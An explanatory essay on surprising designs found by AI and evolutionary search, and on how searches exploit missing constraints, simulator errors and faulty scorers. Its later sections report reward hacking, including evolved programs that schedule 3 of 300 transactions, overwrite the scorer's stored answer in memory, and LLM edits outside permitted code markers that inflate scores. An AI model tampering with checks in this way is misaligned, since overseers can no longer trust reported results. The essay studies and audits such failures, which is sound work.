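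In simulations, 50 designs published in 2025 beat a planned upgrade of the American gravitational-wave detector LIGO for various kinds of signal. The best would let astronomers see about 3.7 times as far, and so observe up to 50 times the volume of space. A simulation can check the quantum noise and the power of the light, but only a working detector would show whether engineers can align and control such a complicated layout. The designs therefore have much weaker support than the ST5 antenna or entanglement by path identity.

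After months of work, Adhikari's team understood one of the AI's strange layouts, which sent light around an extra ring of several kilometres before it left the instrument. The ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. The German magazine Spektrum therefore went too far in reporting that nobody understands why the AI's solution works, though other layouts in the collection remain unexplained.

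Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has tested its designs on real chips. Radio chips need small metal structures that guide and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers normally choose a familiar shape, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions. Sengupta's program instead divides the area into small squares and chooses which ones contain metal. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows about 10^120 patterns. Simulating each candidate's electromagnetic field would be slow, so the program uses a neural network as a surrogate model.

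The patterns look almost random. The group had some of them manufactured, connected them to amplifiers, and measured the finished circuits, which worked over a wide range of frequencies. The measurements were important because a surrogate model can be badly wrong about patterns unlike those it learned from. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand the structures, but that the designs can work better than conventional ones. He has also said the program sometimes proposes designs that don't work, and that engineers still have to correct them.

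Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University used a search to design walking robots from identical modules. Each module is a leg with one motorised joint and its own power and control, and the modules can attach to one another in many arrangements. A neural network compresses the possible bodies into a short list of numbers, and the search changes these numbers and tests the resulting bodies in simulation. Most legged robots resemble dogs or people, but the search produced a variety of bodies unlike any familiar animal. The researchers then built some and ran them outdoors over rough ground, where a bad design could no longer benefit from the simulator's simplifications. If a leg comes off, both it and the remaining modules can keep moving. This toughness comes largely from the modules, which people designed, rather than from the arrangements found by the search.

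### Moves that strong players avoided

Game-playing programs search over moves instead of objects, and their opponents provide the test. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, recalled that some people thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

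AlphaGo won the game, but one win is weak evidence that the move was good. Later evidence is stronger. Go players now consider the move reasonable, and Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that human play had improved under the influence of programs like AlphaGo. Silver also describes how a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. It first rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with new ones, which professionals now study. Much of the human tradition was therefore sound, and the program improved on parts of it.

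The poker program Libratus found a strategy that experts had rejected, which was to sometimes bet many times the pot. Good players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and one and a half times the pot. Noam Brown, who helped create Libratus, says top players had ignored very large bets because bad players make them for no reason. In a 2017 match, Libratus beat leading professionals even though they received a record of all its hands at the end of each day. Very large bets have since become much more common in high-stakes poker.

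### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

In mathematics, a proof can settle whether a surprising design works, and sometimes whether a better one is possible. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the way taught at school takes n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist for large matrices, and the **exponent of matrix multiplication** is the lowest power of n that such methods can approach. Strassen's method of 1969 lowered the best known upper bound on this exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. It can't be lower, because the answer alone has n² entries.

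The true value of the exponent is 9/4 (2.25). In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that achieves it, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reported that month. Outside researchers have independently proved the October result, and a computer has checked the exponent in the proof language Lean.

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard fast method has needed about n log n operations for n measurements, and many experts thought this was the best possible. In October OpenAI published a slightly faster method. In November it proved that the minimum is about n√(log n) operations, in a model where each operation may only combine earlier values by adding multiples of them. For a million measurements, √(log n) is about 4.5 and log n is about 20, although the omitted constant factors could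 easily cancel this gain in practice. The October work also gave a way to multiply very large n-digit whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. The mathematician David Harvey, who had helped to find the n log n multiplication method, noted that most experts had believed it could not be beaten.

These results relied much less on trying out constructions than the antenna or Melvin's experiments did. Finding a fast method is enough to show that one exists, but showing that nothing is faster requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. There are infinitely many, so no search through examples can do it. The lower bounds must therefore have come from mathematical reasoning, as must the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which needed an argument about formulas of every size.

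The faster methods could in principle have come from a search, but probably not from one like AlphaEvolve's. Its 48-multiplication method for 4-by-4 matrices, applied repeatedly to larger ones, gives an exponent of about 2.79. Reaching 2.25 the same way would require a 4-by-4 method with only 22 multiplications. Methods with much lower exponents rely on general arguments about an infinite family of ever-larger constructions. OpenAI's systems may have tried many ideas, as mathematicians do, but these were mostly steps in an argument.

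Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models it used to find cap sets were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. He attributed the discovery to hill climbing over code.

### Proteins from a general-purpose model

For its protein designs of November 2026, OpenAI combined reasoning with search. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target molecule, the first step towards many drugs. Researchers usually design such proteins with specialised models trained on biological data, but OpenAI had GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, produce designs by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

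The laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. That rate is useful if tests are cheap. If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. But about eight in nine designs failed after the models had selected them for testing. A design that binds may also fail as a drug, which must be safe and have the right effect in the body.

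### What collections of stories can show

Many of the best-known surprises reached the public through two collections of researchers' accounts. One of them, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2020), gathers stories about evolutionary algorithms. The organisers requested submissions through mailing lists in the field, received more than 90, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the stories describe designs that exceeded expectations, and others describe software bugs or badly chosen scores.

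Dharna and colleagues published a sequel in August 2026 that also covers other kinds of AI. It has 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new and come directly from the people involved, including Krenn's account of his ten-dimensional state. The rest come from interviews and publications, and Dharna and colleagues sometimes asked the researchers for more detail. They wanted surprises that arose while people were trying to do something else, so they mostly left out staged tests of whether a model would deceive or threaten someone.

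The collections preserve details that would otherwise have been lost, because researchers often treat an odd result as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave the episode out of the paper. First-hand accounts also record what people expected, which scientific papers rarely mention. Lehman and colleagues warn that readers may underestimate the surprise, because an outcome tends to seem obvious once someone has explained it. Retelling can also exaggerate the surprise in accounts written years later. Krenn's account can be partly checked, because the ten-dimensional state appears in his 2015 paper.

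The ST5 antenna shows that a program can produce a design that few engineers would have considered and that works in space. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the searches that produced something ordinary or useless.

A collection of 32 stories is a poor guide to how common surprising results are. If researchers had run a million searches and one in 10,000 gave a result worth telling, the editors would have 100 stories to choose from. If one in ten did, they would have 100,000, and the collection would look much the same although surprises were a thousand times as common. The proportion of triumphs to failures within a collection is no better a guide, since it depends on what people notice, remember and are willing to send in. A robot that exploits a flaw in its test by falling over makes a good story, while a design that is slightly worse than it seems may never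 attract attention. The two actual collections are also not independent samples, because Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to organise both.

The studies of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve report how many of their attempts succeeded. Lohn and colleagues wanted one ST5 antenna design that met the requirements, so they did not collect statistics across runs. To estimate how often searches find unexpected designs that work, researchers would have to choose a set of problems in advance, record every run and test all the winning designs, including ordinary-looking ones.

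## Designs that exploit missing constraints and simulator errors

The designs in the previous section did well in tests that played no part in the search. Those in this section met every written requirement but failed when someone warmed them up, moved them or compared the simulation with reality. In most cases the score was reasonable (the next section covers faulty scores), but nobody had written down a necessary constraint, or a simulator got the physics wrong. Some of these designs did work, though only under narrow conditions or with unwanted side effects, while others never worked at all.

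### A chip that tells two tones apart

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user can change. It is a grid of small cells, and a string of bits sets what each cell computes and which neighbouring cells it takes input from. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to search for that string. He limited the circuit to a 10-by-10 corner of a chip with 4,096 cells. Configuring the corner took 1,800 bits, so the design space held 2^1800, or about 10^542, circuits.

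The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. This would have been easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the waves, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, and even one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure times at least 20,000 times as long as the delays of its own parts, which many people thought was impossible.

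The program tested each of 50 candidates on the real chip rather than in a simulator, playing it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the output was correct except for brief glitches, the last of which disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks.

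Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. About half of the 100 had no wired path to the output. A program held the cells at constant values one after another, and kept a cell fixed if performance did not suffer. In the end only 32 cells had to stay free, including some with no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these badly harmed performance, although no other cell used its result. Such cells must have affected their neighbours by some route other than the normal wires. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

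A logic gate is physically a group of transistors that amplifies its input strongly and passes through all the voltages between its two logic states. Digital design rules usually give every gate time to settle, so engineers can ignore the intermediate voltages and treat the gate as having only two states. Thompson imposed no such rule, and the evolved circuit did not follow it. Its timing seems to rest on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, according to Bird and Layzell in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Later measurements made the timing harder to explain. The circuit settles into a fixed state while its input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflects how long the input had been high.

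A circuit whose timing depends on the physical quirks of its parts will drift when those quirks change. During the search the chip stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt bulb, the output for the high tone sometimes dropped to 0. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

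The best circuit also lost about 7 per cent of its score when it was moved to a different corner of the same chip, and it did worse on another chip of the same model. Some of this decline would happen to any circuit without a clock. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of the same type, in the same room, and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent.

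The missing constraint is that the circuit should work on any chip of its type and at any ordinary temperature. An engineer could have listed it, and Thompson anticipated the problem. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. In a later experiment, the search tested candidates under varied conditions and supplied a 6-megahertz clock signal that they did not have to use. The resulting circuit used the clock and behaved the same in an ordinary digital simulation as it did on the chip. Adding the requirement to the test was apparently enough to make the search produce a more conventional design.

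The original circuit was fragile, but it did tell the tones apart on that chip and in that room. It was also easy to repair. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new corner of the chip, and 100 more generations there restored perfect performance.

### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell, also at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit of ten transistors that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz wave without capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. He used a genetic algorithm that connected the transistors through a board of programmable switches and scored the physical circuit's output for strength, steadiness and closeness to 25 kilohertz. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also had to reward strong output even when it was only noise, to give the search a starting point.

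Half of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a faint signal whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from the computers in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch with a very high resistance made the input sensitive enough to pick up the signal. Many were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near. Layzell described his reaction in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) as "a mixture of respect and humor".

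The circuits passed because the test was short. The program took 20 readings of each circuit at intervals of 100 microseconds, so the test covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. Some of the stray radio signals held steady for that long.

Even the true oscillators depended on incidental details of their components and surroundings. Swapping in nominally identical transistors could change the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was attached, because current leaked to earth through it.

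All of these circuits relied on something outside the design, but the fragile ones differ from the false ones in what they can still do without it. An oscillator that stopped when the soldering iron lost power worked again once the program reloaded it, with the iron on or off, provided that the program set the switches in the original order. An oscillator whose frequency shifts by 30 per cent is a poor one, but it still generates a wave. With the computers switched off, the radio would have had no wave to amplify, and further tuning to the room would not have made it the oscillator Layzell had asked for.

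Two requirements were missing, and one would have been easier to foresee than the other. Anyone who wants a steady wave could think to watch it for longer than 2 milliseconds. An engineer is less likely to write down that the wave must originate inside the circuit, because that is part of what "oscillator" means to an engineer. A complete list of requirements would also have had to mention oscilloscopes, soldering irons and the order in which the program sets the switches. Testing the winning circuit in another room would probably catch more of these problems than a longer list would.

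Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, and they saw the radio as more than a failure because the search had built a sensor for radio waves, which nobody had included in the problem. They argue that this is practically impossible in a simulation, which includes only the influences its author considered relevant. That limit would also have prevented the mistake, because a search can't evolve a working radio in a simulator that doesn't model radio waves.

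### Coils that were there for something else

One search also found a solution that worked reliably on real hardware but that the hardware's owners couldn't tolerate. A tokamak is a fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network to control the coils by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The physicists had spent years refining their own controllers and doubted that a network could match them.

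The first successful controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils installed for a different purpose. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, recalled that this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new control strategy, but they "asked us please not to use it again", because they feared that something would break. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and the new version also controlled the plasma.

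This is the clearest case of a constraint that someone could have listed. The physicists knew about the strain, and Riedmiller says no human designer would have used the coils that way.

Removing the coils from the design space was a blunt repair because it also ruled out any gentle, harmless use of them. A limit on mechanical strain would have kept those uses available, but someone would first have had to work out the strain caused by every pattern of currents. Shrinking the design space is safer when the machine is expensive and the coils are not needed.

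### Creatures that fell over and creatures that broke physics

Testing designs in a simulator can't break anything expensive, but the simulated physics is only as accurate as the code. Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 show two kinds of problem. Sims evolved bodies made of jointed blocks and small neural networks to move them, and scored each creature by its average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or a snake-like wriggle. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to get further.

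Taller creatures can score higher just by falling over. If a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples, its centre ends up 5 metres to one side, an average of half a metre a second over ten seconds. A 20-metre pole scores twice as much, and neither needs any control. The physics in this exploit is correct, since a real pole would also fall, but there was no rule that the motion must come from the creature's own effort. Sims added that constraint by letting each creature settle before scoring began. He might have thought of it earlier by asking where a creature could get energy, since the physics allowed only two sources, its joints and its starting height.

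Other creatures had a third source, which was an error in the simulator. Sims's program advanced time in small steps by a simple rule, the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the textbook case, this rule multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²

Here Δt is the length of the step and ω is the rate of vibration in radians per second. For slow motion the error hardly matters. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight's energy grows by 0.01 per cent per step. If ωΔt is 0.5, it grows by 25 per cent per step and is more than nine times its original value after ten steps. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Creatures he bred for jumping exploited a different error, in the collision code, by knocking the corners of two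 of their own blocks together in a way that threw them into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later had similar trouble with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, so the search produced bodies of only a few cells. Within one long step, the lowest cells sank into the ground. The program then pushed them back out, which added energy that moved the robot along.

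No engineer could have anticipated the corner-to-corner collision without already knowing about the bug. But all these false movements created energy from nothing, and a simulator can track total energy. A rule that rejects any creature whose energy rises by more than its joints supplied would have caught the swimmers, the jumpers and the soft robots, even if nobody knew how they moved. It would not have caught the falling towers, because they conserved energy.

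### One patch after another

Fixing one fault often exposes another. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders got a head start. In the first version the ground was endless, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it, and the seekers never found them. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues cite the use of both repairs as a sign that there is no clear line between a missing constraint and a flawed score.

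Inside the enclosure, the teams developed tactics the researchers had hoped for. Hiders barricaded themselves in with boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over. Then the seekers began to surf, climbing from a ramp onto a box and riding it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator moved an agent by applying a force directly to its body, whether or not its feet were on the ground. On the floor, this shortcut looks just like running, but on top of a box it let a seeker move itself and the box together without pushing against the floor. Hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that made the ramps slip through the wall.

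The endless ground was an easy omission to spot. The flaw in the rule about forces was harder to spot because the rule gave sensible results in every situation the researchers had pictured, and nobody had pictured an agent standing on something that could slide. Whether surfing counts as a false solution depends on the aim. It does catch hiders within the game, but the researchers wanted strategies that a person might use, and a person can't surf on a box this way.

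Lehman and colleagues also describe a project in which William Punch used an evolutionary search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search scored each arrangement with a model of the forces between atoms, which physicists had checked thoroughly. It put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists complained that this was impossible, and Punch's team asked why their model had allowed it. The physicists corrected the model and tried again, but the search found another arrangement that scored very well and broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

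Both sides had a case, since the model was presumably accurate for arrangements like those the physicists had checked, but until then nobody had needed it to handle atoms stacked on one point. A search for the lowest energy goes wherever the model's value is lowest, which may be far from any arrangement for which the model has been compared with experiment. A lens design in the same collection lacked a more ordinary constraint, a maximum thickness. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system that was twice as good as two earlier solutions thought likely to be the best possible. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Any lens maker could have supplied a limit, and adding it would have taken one line.

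### An agent that learned the model instead of the game

When the simulator is a neural network, even its developers can't read its rules. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built such a simulator for a version of Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to stay alive. They trained one network to compress each frame of the game into a short code and a second to predict the next code from the current one and the player's action. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this simulator.

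In early experiments the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, and others that could make a fireball fade out as it began to form. These movements have no such effect in the real game. The predicting network had learned from recorded play how fireballs usually behave, and certain unusual movements led to situations where its predictions were wrong. The controller also had access to the network's internal memory, which made these situations easier to find. Dharna and colleagues quote Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation that such a strategy fails in the real game because it visits states far from the model's training data.

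When the imitation was set to be almost perfectly predictable, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps inside it but 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 that random play lasted. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation's predictions more random, so that a trick that depended on one exact error would often fail. At the best setting, the controller lasted 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, performance in the real game fell again.

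Thompson's circuit lost 7 per cent of its score when he moved it, whereas the first of these controllers lost everything it had learned, as one would expect of a false solution. In general terms, the constraint it broke was to stay where the model is accurate. Nobody could have written that out as a list of forbidden situations, because the errors were unknown until the controller found them. Adding noise works without such a list, but it makes the game harder and less faithful.

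### Checkerboards in topology optimisation

Structural engineers also encounter a false solution, which they understand far better than anyone understands the errors of a neural network. Topology optimisation divides a block into small cells and shifts material between them to make the structure stiffer. Without precautions, the results often contain patches where solid and empty cells alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. These patches would be useless in a real structure because the solid cells touch only at their corners, but the simulation calculates that they are very stiff, for reasons Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund explained in 1995.

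The simulator uses the finite element method, which calculates forces and movements for a grid of simple pieces called elements. The error arises in the basic version, where each cell is one square element.

1. The simulator calculates movement only at the corners of the cells. Inside a cell, it fills in the movement by blending the values at the four corners.
2. Two solid cells that meet at a corner share that point, so the simulator treats them as firmly joined. In a real structure the joint would have no width, and the material around it would give way under any load.
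3. A cell described by four corners can stretch, shear or bend as a whole, but it can't deform sharply near one corner. The simulation therefore has no way to show the joint giving way.
4. Suppose the whole pattern stretches evenly. Each solid cell pulls on its corners. At every interior corner two solid cells meet diagonally and pull with equal force in opposite directions, so the forces balance and the corner stays where even stretching put it.
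5. Each solid cell is then stretched just as it would be inside a solid block, and carries the same load. Half of the cells are solid, so the patch has half the stiffness of a solid block, in every direction at once.

A structure that uses half the material can have at most half the stiffness of the solid, and no real pattern reaches that limit in every direction. For flat structures that are equally stiff in all directions, Zvi Hashin and Shmuel Shtrikman's limit from the 1960s allows at most a quarter.

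| Half the material, arranged as | Share of a solid block's stiffness |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, in the simulation | 1/2 |
| Checkerboard, if built | almost 0 |
| Best real pattern equally stiff in all directions | 1/4 |
| Every cell half dense, with the cubic penalty | 1/8 |

The last row shows why the optimiser produces the pattern. Because of the cubic penalty on half-dense cells, rearranging an evenly grey patch into a checkerboard appears to make it four times as stiff.

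A finer grid just produces a smaller checkerboard if the optimiser can also change the finer cells, because none of the five steps depends on cell size. To expose the error, one has to keep the design fixed and split each cell into many smaller elements for the simulation alone. The corners can then deform, and the calculated stiffness drops sharply. Elements with extra points along their edges also reduce the problem, but both remedies make every simulation slower.

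The usual fix is a **filter**, which prevents the optimiser from setting each cell independently. In one common form, the density the simulator uses for a cell is a weighted average of the values the optimiser has set for that cell and its neighbours. The weight is the filter's radius minus the distance between the cells' centres. With a radius of 1.5 cells, a cell has a weight of 1.5 in its own average, each of the four cells beside it has 0.5, and each of the four diagonal ones has about 0.09. If the optimiser sets a checkerboard pattern, the solid cells come out with a density of 0.48 and the empty ones with 0.52. The patch becomes an almost even grey with about an eighth of the full stiffness, so the checkerboard no longer has a false advantage.

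Engineers did not know they needed a constraint against checkerboards until they saw them. Once they knew the cause, they could use a filter to exclude every checkerboard at once instead of patching designs one by one. But the filter also blurs fine patterns that are real structure. A straight strut one cell wide is sound, yet the filter reduces its density to 0.65 and leaves a faint blur on either side, so the strut keeps less than 30 per cent of its stiffness. The optimiser will therefore avoid thin struts, including any that would have worked. An engineer who wants them has to use smaller cells, which makes the calculation longer.

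## Designs that exploit the scoring program or a learned predictor

Engineers can filter out checkerboards because they know why the simulator overrates them. Nobody has examined the scoring program for a new problem that closely, and a search may be its first hard test. In searches like FunSearch, where new programs build on high-scoring ones, a program that happens to exploit a mistake in the scorer can pass the exploit on to much of the population.

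### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, IBM Research, October 2026) measured this spread by analysing the logs of 600 program searches on five tasks. Three of the tasks were to schedule 300 transactions for high throughput, to plan a cheap way of broadcasting data over a network (Cloudcast), and to schedule the work of servers that run language models (PRISM). The other two were geometry problems: packing circles into a square, and placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle (the Heilbronn problem).

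The study compared three search methods, all using the language model GPT-5 mini. OpenEvolve works much like AlphaEvolve, EvoX also evolves its own rule for selecting programs, and AdaEvolve adapts its search during a run. Each method ran 40 times on each task, with 200 rounds per run. For comparison, the same model made 8,000 attempts at each task from the task description alone.

On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, which was 5.06 times as high as the best independent programs. It had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scorer measured throughput, the amount of work done per unit of time, but didn't check that every transaction was included. A schedule that leaves out 99 per cent of the work presumably finishes very soon. The best complete schedules scored about 4,400.

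Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a program as the winner, but the flaw spread widely within those runs. In the worst one, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit in slightly different code, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as those programs. Once a program scores five times as high as its rivals, the search keeps choosing it as a parent, and most edits leave the flaw in place.

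Keeping only the best of many runs makes the result more likely to be an exploit. If 2.5 per cent of runs end in an exploit that outscores every legitimate program, the best of 40 runs is an exploit with probability 1 − 0.975^40, or about 64 per cent.

### Running the winners again

Oved and colleagues checked the programs by re-running them and counting the transactions each one placed. They checked a candidate only if its score would beat that of the best candidate that had already passed, so each search took about six re-runs instead of 200. The independent programs had to pass the same check.

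| Method on transaction scheduling | Score relative to independent programs, before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 |

EvoX had looked like the weakest method but came out slightly ahead because all 40 of its winners had scheduled every transaction. The audit also covered the other tasks.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Winning programs that did this |
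|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | a schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | a plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | a false price for sending the data | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | a server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | nothing false | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | nothing false | 0 of 120 |

The false prices were the hardest to catch. Cloudcast's simulator took the details of each network link from the candidate's plan instead of from the real network, so a plan could deliver all the data and be priced at a fraction of its true cost. Running the plan again produced the same wrong price, so the researchers had to compare its links with the real ones. PRISM's exploits were the most common but the easiest to remove, because the logs already recorded how many requests each program had answered. The two geometry scorers check the answer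 itself. For example, the Heilbronn scorer rejects any result with a point outside the triangle.

How often exploits appear also depends on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 transaction-scheduling winners they checked included every transaction, but three Cloudcast winners still gave a false price. Designs from one model may therefore exploit a scorer even if designs from another did not.

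### Paying both sides the same

The study's main criticism was of the usual way to compare evolution with independent sampling, which is to give each the same number of candidate programs. An evolved program needs a longer prompt, because the prompt contains the program to be edited and several earlier ones. Each evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while each independent one used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens for the same number of programs.

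With equal tokens and the exploits removed, evolution led by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method. Independent sampling led by about 1 per cent in one, OpenEvolve on Cloudcast. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution led by 23 to 28 per cent. On that problem, the equal token budget also moved AdaEvolve, which had used the most tokens, from second place to third.

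Equalising the budgets did not correct for the false schedule. AdaEvolve's lead on that task was 5.06 under either way of counting, because the search had found the exploit early, using little of its budget.

The comparison probably underrates evolution, because it stopped when the independent programs ran out, at about a fifth of the number of evolved ones, while evolution was still improving. Evolution's average lead at equal tokens was 30 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 per cent on GPT-5 mini, though the two models were tested on different sets of tasks. The audit shows that an impressive margin can come from failing to check the winner or from comparing methods on unequal budgets, but it doesn't show that evolution is useless.

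### Programs that tampered with their scorer

Unlike an incomplete schedule, some evolved programs have altered the scorer itself. Alex Novikov told Dharna and colleagues about several that his team saw while using FunSearch. The scorer checked each candidate's output against a stored correct answer. One program found that answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. Others changed their own input or variables outside the function. Some returned complex numbers where the scorer expected ordinary ones, or identical vectors, which triggered special cases in the scoring code.

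Novikov thinks that searches over code are more prone to exploiting the scorer than searches over more restricted objects. A bent-wire antenna can't rewrite the simulator that scores it, but a candidate program may run on the same machine as its scorer and can change anything the scorer leaves unprotected. Language models have also learned from a lot of code, which makes them more likely to write such an exploit by accident. FunSearch's models, which were simple by later standards, sometimes guessed which functions a library contained from its name. A model doesn't need to intend to cheat, because it is enough for one edit in many thousands to alter the scorer and raise the score.

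*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a case in which the damage came from deleting a few characters. A language model stores a key and a value for every token of its prompt, and for long prompts this store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens to discard. To save memory, the researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve eviction policies, and scored them by how well the model answered questions afterwards.

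In two runs, the best policy scored 95.6 on the full test while supposedly discarding 88 per cent of the tokens. The model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. This was suspiciously close, so the researchers looked at which tokens remained and found all of them. The selection code was supposed to work in two steps:

1. Rearrange the list of tokens so that the k most important come last.
2. Keep only the last k, with a short piece of code written `[-k:]`.

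The language model had dropped the second step. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the policy should have kept about 490, but it returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not count the returned tokens.

The two policies had received the same false score. After the researchers restored the missing step, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6, so the first policy was respectable and the second very poor. The best policy from the whole project scored 84.6. The evaluator now treats a policy as invalid if it keeps the wrong number of tokens, however well the model answers.

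The other failure came in a longer run, which also lacked a working check on the number of tokens. This time, markers in the file showed which section the language model was supposed to edit, and the selection code lay outside it. By round 1,073 the search had found a genuine policy that scored 90.7 at a setting that required discarding 83 per cent of the tokens, about half a point below the project's best policy at that setting. By round 1,264 a new candidate scoring 95.6 had replaced it. The model had edited the selection code and removed the same few characters as before. The prompt had never explained the markers, and OpenEvolve accepted edits outside them.

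The exploit produced a useless winner, and the search did not keep the genuinely good policy it had found earlier. Poudel and colleagues were able to recover that policy from round 1,073 and report it as the run's result only because the logs still contained it.

### Scores that were partly luck

A scorer with no loophole can still mislead a search if its scores vary by chance. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind described using AlphaEvolve to improve **probes**, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals and flag requests for help with cyber attacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and scored each by its weighted error on a validation set.

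Training a probe starts from random numbers, so the same design can score better on one attempt than on another. A search that keeps the best-scoring designs will therefore keep some that were merely lucky. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in their run came partly from such luck. If 2,500 equally good designs had normally distributed random errors, the top-scoring one would typically appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than it was. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design several times. Averaging four attempts, for example, halves the standard deviation.

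The search still reduced the error on separate test data, from 3.5 per cent for the original design to 2.5 per cent for the final one, though this was a smaller gain than expected from the validation scores. In a related search, the team also had to fix an ordinary loophole in the scorer, which counted a missing response as a success. They advise starting with short runs, tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise, and fixing the scorer before a longer run.

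### Loopholes in mathematical checks

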